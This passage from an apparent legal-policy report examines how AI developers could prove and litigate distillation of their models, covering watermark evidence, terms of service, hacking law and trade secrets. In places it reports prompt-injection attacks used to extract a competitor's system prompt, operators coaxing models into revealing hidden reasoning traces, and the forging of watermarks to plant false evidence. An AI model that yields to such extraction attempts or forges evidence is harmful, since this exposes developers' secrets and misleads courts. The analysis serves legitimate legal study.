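| Similar style or name | API | Very little |

### When a model gives another model's name

A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT wasn't necessarily distilled from one of them, though users sometimes conclude that it was. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and if a developer doesn't filter them out of the training data, the model can learn to do the same. The name also depends on the model's standing instructions, which a reseller or customer can write.

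The answer may have come from Claude, if the user's question to "Kimi" was among those that Moonshot allegedly forwarded. In that case, the answer would be evidence of forwarding but not of what Kimi had trained on. A careful distiller can also delete the teacher's name from the collected answers with a simple search, so a model that gives its own name may still be a copy.

A watermark test can also mislead if the suspect's API forwards queries to Claude, because the returned text would carry Claude's full watermark even if the suspect's own model had never trained on Claude's output. It is safest for the examiner to run the suspect's weights on a separate computer.

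### Who watermarks text, and why

Anthropic says it watermarks Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026. Its explanation doesn't mention distillation. Google has built its SynthID watermark into Gemini, according to InfoQ (2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents SynthID as a way to help people understand how content was made. OpenAI uses SynthID for images, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The newsletter God of Prompt wrote in August that OpenAI had not yet put a text watermark into ChatGPT.

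None of the three companies publicly gives detecting distillation as a reason for watermarking text. Meta's researchers are more explicit. Their paper introducing TextSeal, the watermark that Chang and colleagues used in most of their tests, mentions "distillation protection" in its title. Anthropic and Google could use their existing keys to detect distillation without announcing it.

Claude's watermark has drawbacks as a tool against distillers. Code and factual answers contain less of it, and coding is one of the skills distillers want most. It also doesn't identify the customer, so Anthropic would still need account logs to show who collected the text. The watermark came too late for the campaigns whose size Anthropic has published, all of which ended by July 2026. Anthropic has since extended it to many older models, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*,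 but this doesn't mark answers that distillers already have.

The dates also cast doubt on an official accusation. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said watermarks from American language models were turning up in many Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. He named no companies and gave no technical evidence. He can't have meant Claude's current text watermark, because Anthropic introduced it the following month. He may have meant Gemini's or a secret watermark, or used the word loosely for things like a model calling itself Claude.

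That same week, researchers told the *South China Morning Post* that there was no evidence for the American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, and some also pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The argument from innovation is weak, because a developer can invent new methods and still train on a rival's answers. The objection about evidence is fair as long as officials don't publish what they found.

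### What a match would prove

A positive test shows that the provider's text probably reached the suspect's training data, but not how it got there. It could have come from websites or public training datasets where people post Claude's answers. It could also have come through another model. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* (2023) describes how a student model can learn to produce watermarked text itself, so a developer who trains on that model's output could pick up traces of the watermark without ever sending Claude a request.

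Watermark tests can miss copying when only a small share of the student's training data is watermarked. Chang and colleagues' test found nothing when 10% of the training examples had the watermark, so a few stray web pages are unlikely to set it off. Sander and colleagues' test, which uses the student's weights, could detect 5%. A more sensitive test catches more distillers but is also more likely to flag developers whose data contained AI text by accident.

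Someone could also plant a watermark as false evidence of copying. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* warns that people can forge watermarks and recommends against using them to blame a particular model. For example, a forger could imitate a provider's watermark in a set of math solutions that looks useful, publish it, and wait for developers to train on it.

False ownership claims are easier to make if the claimant can choose the key after seeing the suspect's text. By the exact calculation above, someone who tried about 450,000 keys on an ordinary text of 200 tokens would expect one to produce 80 green tokens. A provider can rule this out by publishing a hash of its key before the dispute. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but it lets an expert confirm later that the provider hasn't changed it. Even with this safeguard, a student model trained on two teachers' outputs could carry both watermarks,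 and both providers' claims would be true.

Testing many models also makes a false match more likely. If a provider tests 100 models that aren't copies at a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false match is $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$. A provider that alleges copying should therefore disclose every model and key it tested, including those that produced no match.

### What an outside expert would need

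The provider has good reasons to keep its key secret, because a copier who had it could find and discard the most heavily watermarked text, and a forger could use it to imitate the watermark. But if only the provider can run the test, the accused company has to trust the provider's result. Outsiders have tried to detect watermarks without the key by checking whether the preceding words shift a model's choices the way a green list would. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which examines a commercial model, points out that a model's own preference for one word after certain others can look exactly like a watermark.

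A court could instead appoint an expert who receives the key in confidence. The expert could mix the real key with 999 decoys and have an assistant rank them without knowing which one is real. The expert would also need a fixed copy of the suspect model, because a company can replace the model behind its API at any time. For comparison, the expert should test models that could not have trained on the provider's answers, ideally including an earlier version of the suspect model.

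Anthropic lets regulators, police and independent researchers apply to use its watermark detector. It built the detector to check ordinary texts, so the detector may miss the much fainter trace in text from a model trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic describes a detected watermark as "not fully conclusive", even for text that Claude may have written directly.

No court is known to have ruled on whether an inherited watermark proves distillation. A US federal judge deciding whether to admit such evidence would consider, among other things, whether researchers had tested the method, what its error rate was and whether other experts accepted it. Watermark tests have an advantage over comparisons of style, because an expert can calculate how often they would wrongly identify a model as distilled. But Chang and colleagues' largest student model had 8.2 billion parameters and had trained on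 one teacher's math solutions, and a defendant would argue that the results don't apply to a frontier model trained on data from many sources. A match might be more useful early in a lawsuit, if it persuaded the judge to order the defendant to hand over its training records.

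## Terms of service and computer-access law

A developer that can show that a rival trained on its model's answers still needs a legal claim. It can sue for breach of contract, because the leading developers forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. This claim works best against a customer who signed up openly. American law also punishes people who get into a computer without permission, and a claim on that ground works best against someone who used stolen credentials.

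### What customers agree to

The table compares the rules for business customers in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* with Google's rules for the Gemini API. Google's wording on competing models and extraction dates from February 2025, when Henderson and Lemley collected such clauses from eight developers for *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025).

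| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing models | No access "to build a competing product or service" | No use of output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete" | No use to "develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Extraction | No reverse engineering or duplication | No extracting data except as the service permits | No extracting or replicating any part of the model |
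| Resale | Only with Anthropic's approval | No buying, selling or transferring API keys | No sublicensing of the API |
| Regions | Supported regions only | Supported countries only | Available regions only |

Differences in wording between providers' terms could decide a case. Suppose a company collects a model's answers for a customer-service product and two years later trains a rival chatbot on them. OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, so the later training breaks its rule. Anthropic restricts the purpose for which customers use Claude, so the company could argue that it didn't intend to train a rival when it asked the questions.

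None of the three providers can forbid automated requests through an API, since that is what an API is for, but they can forbid them in products meant for people. Anthropic's consumer terms ban scraping and automated access (Jenkins, 2026, *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*), and OpenAI's *Education Terms* forbid users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically". A distiller who uses software to query a model through thousands of cheap subscriptions therefore breaks a rule that the provider can check in its own records. If the distiller uses the API instead, the provider has to prove what the distiller did with the answers.

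Developers of open models differ on whether users may train other models on the outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT License and noted that users may distill it to train other language models. Meta barred users of Llama 2 from using its outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, it dropped that ban and instead required the names of the resulting models to begin with "Llama". According to Henderson and Lemley's survey, Stability AI still barred users of its Stable Diffusion 3 Medium image model from using the outputs to create other foundational models.

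Restrictions on open models are hard to enforce. People often upload copies with the license changed or missing, so later users may never see the restrictions. The developer also can't enforce them by closing a user's account. Open-source licenses usually work because a user who breaks them loses the copyright owner's permission to copy the software, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights at all.

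### Proving a breach of contract

Agreement to the terms is the easiest thing to prove against a direct customer. US courts regularly enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a person accepts by clicking a button. They are much less willing to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which a website posts without asking anyone to accept them. Meta lost a 2024 case against the data company Bright Data because Bright Data could collect public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in to an account subject to the terms. A developer can avoid this problem by requiring an account.

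A distiller who signs up under a false name has still accepted the terms. But one who buys access from a "transfer station" may never have seen them, and someone who uses a stolen API key has made no agreement with the provider.

The developer must also identify the company behind the account. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that this becomes difficult when access runs through several accounts, intermediaries and countries. A contract generally binds only the people who made it. If a distiller told a reseller to open accounts on its behalf, the law of agency could make the distiller a party to the contract even though the contract didn't name it. But a reseller who sells access to anyone who pays isn't acting as the distiller's agent.

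The developer could sue the reseller instead. Henderson and Lemley thought that someone who ran queries for a third party would probably not break any rules, because AI companies generally let customers share their outputs. Anthropic's current business terms weaken that argument, since they forbid unapproved resale and helping others build a competing product. But the reseller may be a shell company with no money. To hold MiniMax responsible for the reseller it allegedly set up, Anthropic would have to prove that MiniMax controlled it.

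In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler (2026) describes a likely defense to a claim of breach, which is that the company used the other model only to check its own. Elon Musk said in court that it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. Checking and distillation can both involve many structured queries and saved answers, so the developer may need the defendant's training records to tell them apart.

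This defense could still fail under the contract, because a company that uses Claude to test a rival chatbot is arguably using it "to build a competing product", whether or not it trains on the answers. The developer could also base its claim on breaches that are easier to prove, such as violations of its restrictions on resale and regional access.

Damages are a bigger problem, partly because of Anthropic's own terms. Anthropic and its customers agree that neither can recover lost profits from the other, and that damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June involved 28.8 million exchanges. At an illustrative two cents each, the fees would come to

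$$28{,}800{,}000\times\$0.02=\$576{,}000.$$

The liability cap would be the most Anthropic could recover for breach of contract, and only if it could prove that much harm. The cap, which also limits customers' claims against Anthropic, applies even when a distiller has taken answers worth far more than their price.

A fraud claim might avoid the contract's cap on damages. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, though it can limit them for a simple breach. A distiller who lied about its identity to get an account may have committed fraud, but Anthropic would still have to show how much money the lie cost it.

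Anthropic's terms leave both sides free to seek a court order in addition to money. The order could require the distiller to stop or to delete the collected answers. An order to delete a model trained on those answers would do more, but it would achieve little if the distiller had already published the weights and thousands of people had downloaded them.

The last difficulty is finding a tribunal that can make a foreign company comply. Most of Anthropic's customers outside Europe must take claims for damages to an arbitrator in San Francisco. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found arbitration clauses in the terms of 51% of the 86 AI tools it examined. Many of these clauses make an exception for intellectual property disputes.

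Arbitration may help against a Chinese customer. Chinese courts have enforced American court judgments only occasionally, but they must normally enforce foreign arbitration awards because China belongs to the New York Convention. However, an arbitrator has no power over a distiller who never agreed to the terms. Evidence is also harder to get, because Chinese companies need official permission to give a foreign court data stored in China. A distiller with offices or money in the United States would be much easier to pursue.

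### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

A developer that proves all this could still lose because of copyright preemption. In the United States, contract law is mostly state law, and federal law overrides it where they conflict. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act bars state-law claims that assert rights equivalent to a copyright owner's, such as the right to control copying. The bar can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise states could give people exclusive rights over facts and other material that Congress left free for everyone to use.

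A developer with good evidence of copying can still lose a claim for breach of its terms of service, as *ML Genius v. Google* shows. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results. Genius had watermarked the transcriptions with a mix of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Since Genius didn't own the lyrics, it sued for breach of its terms of service. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, rejected the claim in 2022 because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

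The Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, took a different view of contracts in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). A man had bought a telephone directory on disc and sold the listings online, although the license allowed only non-commercial use. The court enforced the license. It reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only those who agree to it, while a copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed this decision.

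*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) concerned a broader kind of preemption, in which a state-law claim is barred because it would undermine the purposes of federal law. Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold them. Judge William Alsup, in California, gave three reasons for blocking X's claims:

1. Users own their posts and had given X only a non-exclusive license, so X had no right to keep others from copying them.
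2. X's terms would have prevented people from relying on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.
3. X was trying to control material that copyright leaves free, such as usernames and likes.

Alsup added that the case involved standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of people, rather than a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. He later let X proceed with a separate claim that scraping had caused server failures. A developer could bring a similar claim only if a distiller's requests disrupted its service, which is unlikely when the requests are spread across thousands of accounts.

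### The case against AI terms, and the replies

Henderson and Lemley argue that bans on competing models are the AI terms least likely to survive in court. They consider distillation almost identical to the *Genius* case, because an AI developer also claims control over copying text that it probably doesn't own. They think the ban conflicts with copyright law in all the ways that concerned Alsup. They also see "a certain hypocrisy" in AI developers defending their own training on other people's work as fair use, then using contracts to deny rivals the same defense.

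They also argue that enforcing the terms would be bad policy because it would concentrate power in a few companies and discourage honest research, since careful researchers are more likely than determined distillers to obey a legally doubtful rule. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. Their conclusion is less sweeping than their title, because they accept that a developer might succeed against a customer who actually agreed to the terms, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

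A developer can reply that an AI service differs from a public website. Google could read Genius's lyrics as easily as anyone else, while a distiller needs an account to question Claude. The developer can also say that it lets customers copy and publish the answers freely and objects only to their use in building a competitor. Henderson and Lemley themselves think courts may allow developers to forbid harmful uses such as impersonating people. They would treat a ban on competing models differently because it comes closer to giving the developer a copyright. A court that follows *ProCD* might not accept that distinction.

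Companies have also won comparable cases. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld about $3.8 million in contract damages against a software company that had studied a rival's program in breach of its license and made a competing product. In 2022, a judge found that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by scraping users' profiles, and hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment. These cases make it hard to say that such terms are generally unenforceable, though copyright protected the *Bowers* program and probably doesn't protect AI answers.

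The outcome may depend on where the case is heard. Anthropic's terms send lawsuits over its American contracts to courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. Henderson and Lemley say only that this circuit has "perhaps" rejected the *ProCD* approach. In a claim for damages, an arbitrator would decide the question, and courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision because of a legal mistake.

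Terms that may be unenforceable can still influence companies that want to avoid a lawsuit, just as OpenAI's terms helped keep Alpaca non-commercial. A provider can also close an account without going to court. Anthropic's terms let it suspend customers it reasonably believes are breaking the rules, which requires less evidence than winning damages would.

### Clauses that keep customers from competing

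Developers also face an objection from competition law. American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. hiQ, for example, failed to persuade a judge that LinkedIn was breaking antitrust law by refusing it access. Courts are more suspicious when a company offers access on condition that the customer doesn't compete. In 2024, a judge allowed a lawsuit against LinkedIn to proceed. The suit alleged that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that had agreed not to compete with it.

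Henderson and Lemley point out that agreements not to compete often violate antitrust law when made between competitors, and that a California statute voids such agreements. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that courts should judge these restrictions between businesses by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. A developer could therefore try to justify its non-compete clause.

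Anthropic could argue that rivals who train on Claude's answers avoid much of the cost of research, which leaves Anthropic less reason to pay for it. This argument justifies a ban on training with the answers better than it justifies Anthropic's wider ban on using Claude "to build a competing product". The wider ban also covers a startup that has Claude write the software for a competing chatbot but never trains on Claude's answers. Stopping that startup does little to prevent imitation and mainly denies a competitor a useful tool, much as if the maker of a word processor forbade customers to use it to write a rival program.

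The size of the developer matters too. A customer who rejects one company's terms can go to another, which limits the harm. Switching helps less when the leading companies all impose similar bans, though similar clauses aren't proof that the companies coordinated.

Jenkins says such terms may be unfair to consumers under EU law. She also connects them with Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to stop customers from using their subscriptions with outside programming tools, which she thinks could push developers towards Anthropic's own tool. She argues that regulators should examine such restrictions if Anthropic had substantial market power. Her argument is a stronger objection to the limits on outside tools than to a ban on distillation, because a customer who uses several models side by side isn't necessarily training a new one.

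### When breaking the rules is hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The government can prosecute, and victims can sue if they meet certain conditions, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in counts towards that amount.

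For years, many courts held that people exceeded their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that his department allowed him to search only for police work. The Court ruled that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may or may not enter a particular part of a computer system, and the reason for entering doesn't matter.

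The Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a written rule can too. This matters for distillation because developers use both. For example, Anthropic's regional policy excludes users in China, and its servers can also block connections from there.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had logged in to Facebook through its users' accounts, with their permission, to promote a service that combined several social networks. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but the company switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that continuing to access the site after the letter did. Neither technical workarounds nor help from others excused the company.

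LinkedIn sent hiQ a similar letter, but hiQ was collecting profiles that anyone could see without a password. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court concluded that the Act probably didn't apply, because viewing a public page requires no permission that LinkedIn could revoke. When hiQ later settled, however, the agreed judgment also covered its use of fake accounts to see pages behind LinkedIn's login. An agreed judgment doesn't bind other courts, but most distillation campaigns resemble the use of fake accounts more than the scraping of public pages.

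### Three kinds of distiller

A company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a model on the answers has probably not violated the Act, because the provider authorized its access and, under *Van Buren*, a bad purpose doesn't make that access unauthorized. Henderson and Lemley would say the same of a customer who tricks a model into answering a question it was trained to refuse, since asking a clever question isn't like guessing a password. Some other scholars think getting around a model's safeguards could sometimes count as unauthorized access.

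The case is harder when a distiller gets Claude to reveal an encrypted reasoning trace. A developer could argue that encryption puts the trace off limits, even to a customer who may use the rest of the service. The distiller would reply that it only sent messages to a model it was allowed to query. No court is known to have decided this question.

A banned customer who comes back under a false name has a weaker defense. Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts and proxies to get around a ban could violate the Act, and *Power Ventures* supports that view. The developer would have to prove that the same company was behind both accounts and knew it was no longer allowed to use the service. An automatic notice to a disposable email address may not be enough to prove that it knew. A letter to the company's headquarters barring the company and anyone acting for it from using the service would make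 the case much stronger and cost almost nothing.

Someone who uses a stolen API key faces the greatest legal risk. The key works like a password, and neither its owner nor the provider has authorized that person to use it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to get protected records. The website was public, but the records required a login. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to sell passwords or similar information with intent to defraud, so the government could prosecute someone who resold stolen keys but never sent a request to the model.

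The company that distills the model may still escape liability. If it bought access from a transfer station, it might say that it didn't know the keys were stolen, and prosecutors would have to prove that it did. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought finished transcripts. If that is all SenseTime did, it never accessed Anthropic's computers. It might still be liable for conspiracy if it arranged the collection in advance.

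Even a successful claim may bring in little money. In *Van Buren*, the Court tied the losses covered by the Act to technical harm, such as damaged files, rather than the misuse of information. A developer could probably recover the cost of its investigation but not the value of the model's answers. Facebook won about $80,000 in damages from Power Ventures after eight years of litigation. Criminal penalties are heavier, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

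### Why developers haven't sued

No AI developer is publicly known to have sued anyone over unauthorized distillation. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though they had seen companies threaten to do so. In May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision directly on the subject.

OpenAI could sue xAI, an American company, over the distillation that Musk admitted in court, without having to trace resellers or enforce a judgment abroad. It apparently hasn't, which suggests that developers have reasons to avoid court besides the difficulty of suing companies in China.

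One reason not to sue is that a win could also hurt the developer. AI developers have trained their models on enormous amounts of text from websites, sometimes against the sites' terms. If OpenAI persuaded a court that terms of service can forbid training, website owners could use the decision against OpenAI. If it lost, distillers would know that the ban was unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley suggest that similar worries may explain why Google hadn't sued the companies that reportedly scraped YouTube. Arbitration would reduce this risk, because arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind courts.

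A lawsuit would also let the defendant request the developer's internal documents. The defendant would want to see how the developer detects distillers, how often it accuses innocent customers and whether it has trained on other companies' models. A judge could keep the documents confidential, but the developer would still have to give them to the defendant's lawyers. Closing the accounts is faster and requires no disclosure.

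A reseller that uses stolen keys would make a better first defendant than a paying customer. The developer could sue the reseller for fraud and unauthorized access without asking the court to decide whether customers may train on the answers they buy. Winning might close one source of cheap access and produce records that identify the reseller's customers.

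## Trade secret law

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but anyone who knowingly takes or uses a stolen trade secret can be liable, including a company that bought it from a reseller. American law clearly protects a model's weights as trade secrets, but lawyers disagree about whether it also protects what a distiller learns from the model's answers.

### What counts as a trade secret

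The main US statute for private lawsuits is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A company that sues under it has to prove four things:

1. Competitors don't generally know the information and couldn't easily discover it by proper means.
2. The information has economic value because it is secret.
3. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
4. The defendant acquired it by improper means, or disclosed or used it while having reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly.

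Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, and breaking a duty of secrecy or getting someone else to break it. Congress expressly excluded reverse engineering, which is studying a product or taking it apart to find out how it works. A rival may therefore buy a machine, take it apart and use what it learns.

A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret. It can also award damages for the owner's losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was willful and malicious, it can award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

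### Stolen files and the case of Linwei Ding

Tishler thinks weights "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret, as do a developer's private training methods. Very few people can open the weights file, and a rival would pay a great deal for it. The law requires only reasonable protection, so Anthropic's admission that it can't reliably stop the most capable governments shouldn't defeat its claim. The same reasoning applies to source code and chip designs. But if a thief publishes the weights and thousands of people download them, the weights soon stop being secret. The developer could still sue the thief, but it would have a much weaker case against people who downloaded the file later.

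Trade secret theft is also a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which creates two offenses. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, with both. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), they said he joined Google in 2019 and began taking documents in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. The documents he took described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. The indictment alleged that he pasted text into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved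 it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of espionage and seven of theft, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to help China's government or knew that he would. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, though he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

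Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

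Ding's theft convictions show that the law can work when someone within reach of American police copies identifiable files. His sentence is a weaker deterrent, because such files could be worth far more to a rival than he has to pay.

### Engineers who change employers

Ding's case was criminal, but AI companies also sue each other when staff leave. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute these suits to fierce competition for engineers and the weak protection that other intellectual property law gives AI.

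In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to get secrets about the chatbot Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good on June 15. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. An employer that wants to sue the rival as well as the departing engineer therefore needs evidence of what the rival itself did.

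Apple is trying to supply that kind of evidence in a suit it filed against OpenAI in July 2026 over consumer hardware, not AI models. Apple first named two former employees and a hardware startup that OpenAI had acquired. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and alleged "misappropriation at the organizational level". If Apple proves that so many people brought its files, a court may be more likely to believe that managers knew.

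If its case had continued, xAI would also have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes proving use as one of the hardest issues in such cases. A stolen method for choosing training data leaves no obvious copy in the model, whereas a stolen chip design may be recognizable in the finished chip.

An engineer who leaves an AI company could also know which prompts draw the most useful training data out of its model. Tishler thinks the company might be able to protect that knowledge as a trade secret, even if its terms allowed every query the engineer's new employer sent.

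### Whether distillation takes a secret

A distiller without inside knowledge sees only a model's answers. On one theory, this can still be theft because the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", a phrase Tishler quotes from another analysis. Developers spend billions of dollars producing a model's abilities and let customers use them only through a controlled service. Each answer reveals very little, but on this theory a distiller who collects millions has taken something the developer chose not to release. A distiller who opens accounts under false names has also used misrepresentation, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act lists as an improper means.

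The main objection to a trade secret claim is that a model's answers may not be secret. Sokhansanj points out that anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, and Jenkins calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat them as secret when thousands of users can see them. Developers also let customers publish the answers, so customers have no duty to keep them confidential.

Using a false name to get access doesn't remove this objection. Suppose a bakery sells its cakes to anyone except other bakers, and a rival sends someone to buy one under a false name. The rival lied but got only a cake, and any other customer could have tried to work out the recipe from it. To win a trade secret case, the bakery would need to show that the lie gave the rival something other customers couldn't get.

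The aggregate theory also describes distillation inaccurately. A student model usually starts from different weights and develops its own internal representations, so the distiller hasn't copied the teacher's. The developer could answer that its secret is the model's abilities, such as skill at programming. But such a general ability is hardly information that one company can own, and US courts expect a plaintiff to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from common knowledge.

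### Forty-three million insurance quotes

The best precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices, and anyone could ask its website for a quote. Its rivals used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that this could be theft even though each quote was public. The court reasoned that Compulife had allowed people to look up as many quotes as they could, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The case went back to the lower court, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld a finding that the rivals had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets.

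Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because Compulife's secret was a proprietary database and the case also involved allegations of copied software code. Compulife's prices were already in its database, so collecting enough quotes rebuilt part of it. A language model contains no comparable list of answers, so collecting a million answers does not rebuild part of its weights.

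The court's point about robots is weaker against an API customer, who is supposed to use software, than against someone who automates thousands of cheap subscriptions or opens thousands of accounts to get around the limit on each. The second kind of distiller, like Compulife's rivals, has collected far more than the provider agreed to give any one user. Courts in California, where most such suits would probably begin, don't have to follow the Eleventh Circuit.

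### Tricking a model into revealing its instructions

A model may also reveal text that its developer meant to hide from everyone. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway used a medical practitioner's credentials to gain access and then repeatedly asked the AI for its system prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* says OpenEvidence counted dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, messages written to make a model disregard its instructions.

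A system prompt is a better candidate for protection than a model's general abilities because it is a fixed text that the company wrote and can show to a judge. But the company's own software may reveal it. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), writing about a similar OpenEvidence lawsuit, asked whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret. That should depend on how freely the model provides them. If any doctor could get the system prompt by asking once, competitors could easily discover it by proper means. The need for dozens of attacks through someone else's login would suggest that the company had protected it.

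The court never ruled on this. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was voluntary and without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could raise the claims again, and that it planned to do so in the Doximity suit. Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss that suit, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition. Sokhansanj mentions a lawsuit of this kind that settled, which is true of OpenEvidence's third case, against Veracity Health, but not of the Pathway case.

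### Hidden reasoning

The reasoning traces that developers hide from customers are more like a system prompt than ordinary answers. Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would change if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning, but he wrote in July 2026 that there was "no evidence that's happening". By contrast, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February as extracting Claude's chain of thought.

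Anthropic's February account was more ambiguous than either suggests. DeepSeek had Claude imagine reasoning, which produced new text rather than revealing a hidden trace. Moonshot tried to extract real traces, but Anthropic didn't say how often it succeeded.

Later, in September, OpenAI said that operators had got its models to reveal hidden reasoning. In October, Anthropic claimed to have sharply reduced such extraction, which implies that distillers had been getting a substantial amount. US agencies have also accused Chinese developers of trying to extract hidden reasoning. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are accurate, Sokhansanj's factual premise no longer holds, but nobody outside these companies can check the logs.

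A developer that encrypts its model's reasoning traces has a good claim that they are secret. The traces also appear to have value, since Anthropic found that full traces train a better student model than summaries do. A distiller could reply that the model writes a new trace for each question, that the customer pays for it, and that no single trace is worth much. This reply is weaker if the distiller collected a million traces, because all of them were hidden, unlike ordinary answers.

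Reasoning traces from models that displayed them openly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can't qualify as trade secrets. A judge also might not treat every step-by-step explanation as hidden reasoning. The text Alibaba allegedly had Claude write, for example, may have been an ordinary explanation that any customer could request.

### What a court would need to see

The developer's server logs would be the most important evidence, because they can show whether a distiller received the actual trace. The table lists what a developer would have to prove about hidden reasoning and how a distiller might respond.

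| The developer must prove | Useful evidence | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The distiller obtained secret text | Answers that match the hidden traces word for word | Claude invented the reasoning on request |
| The text had value | Tests of students trained with and without traces | Summaries work almost as well |
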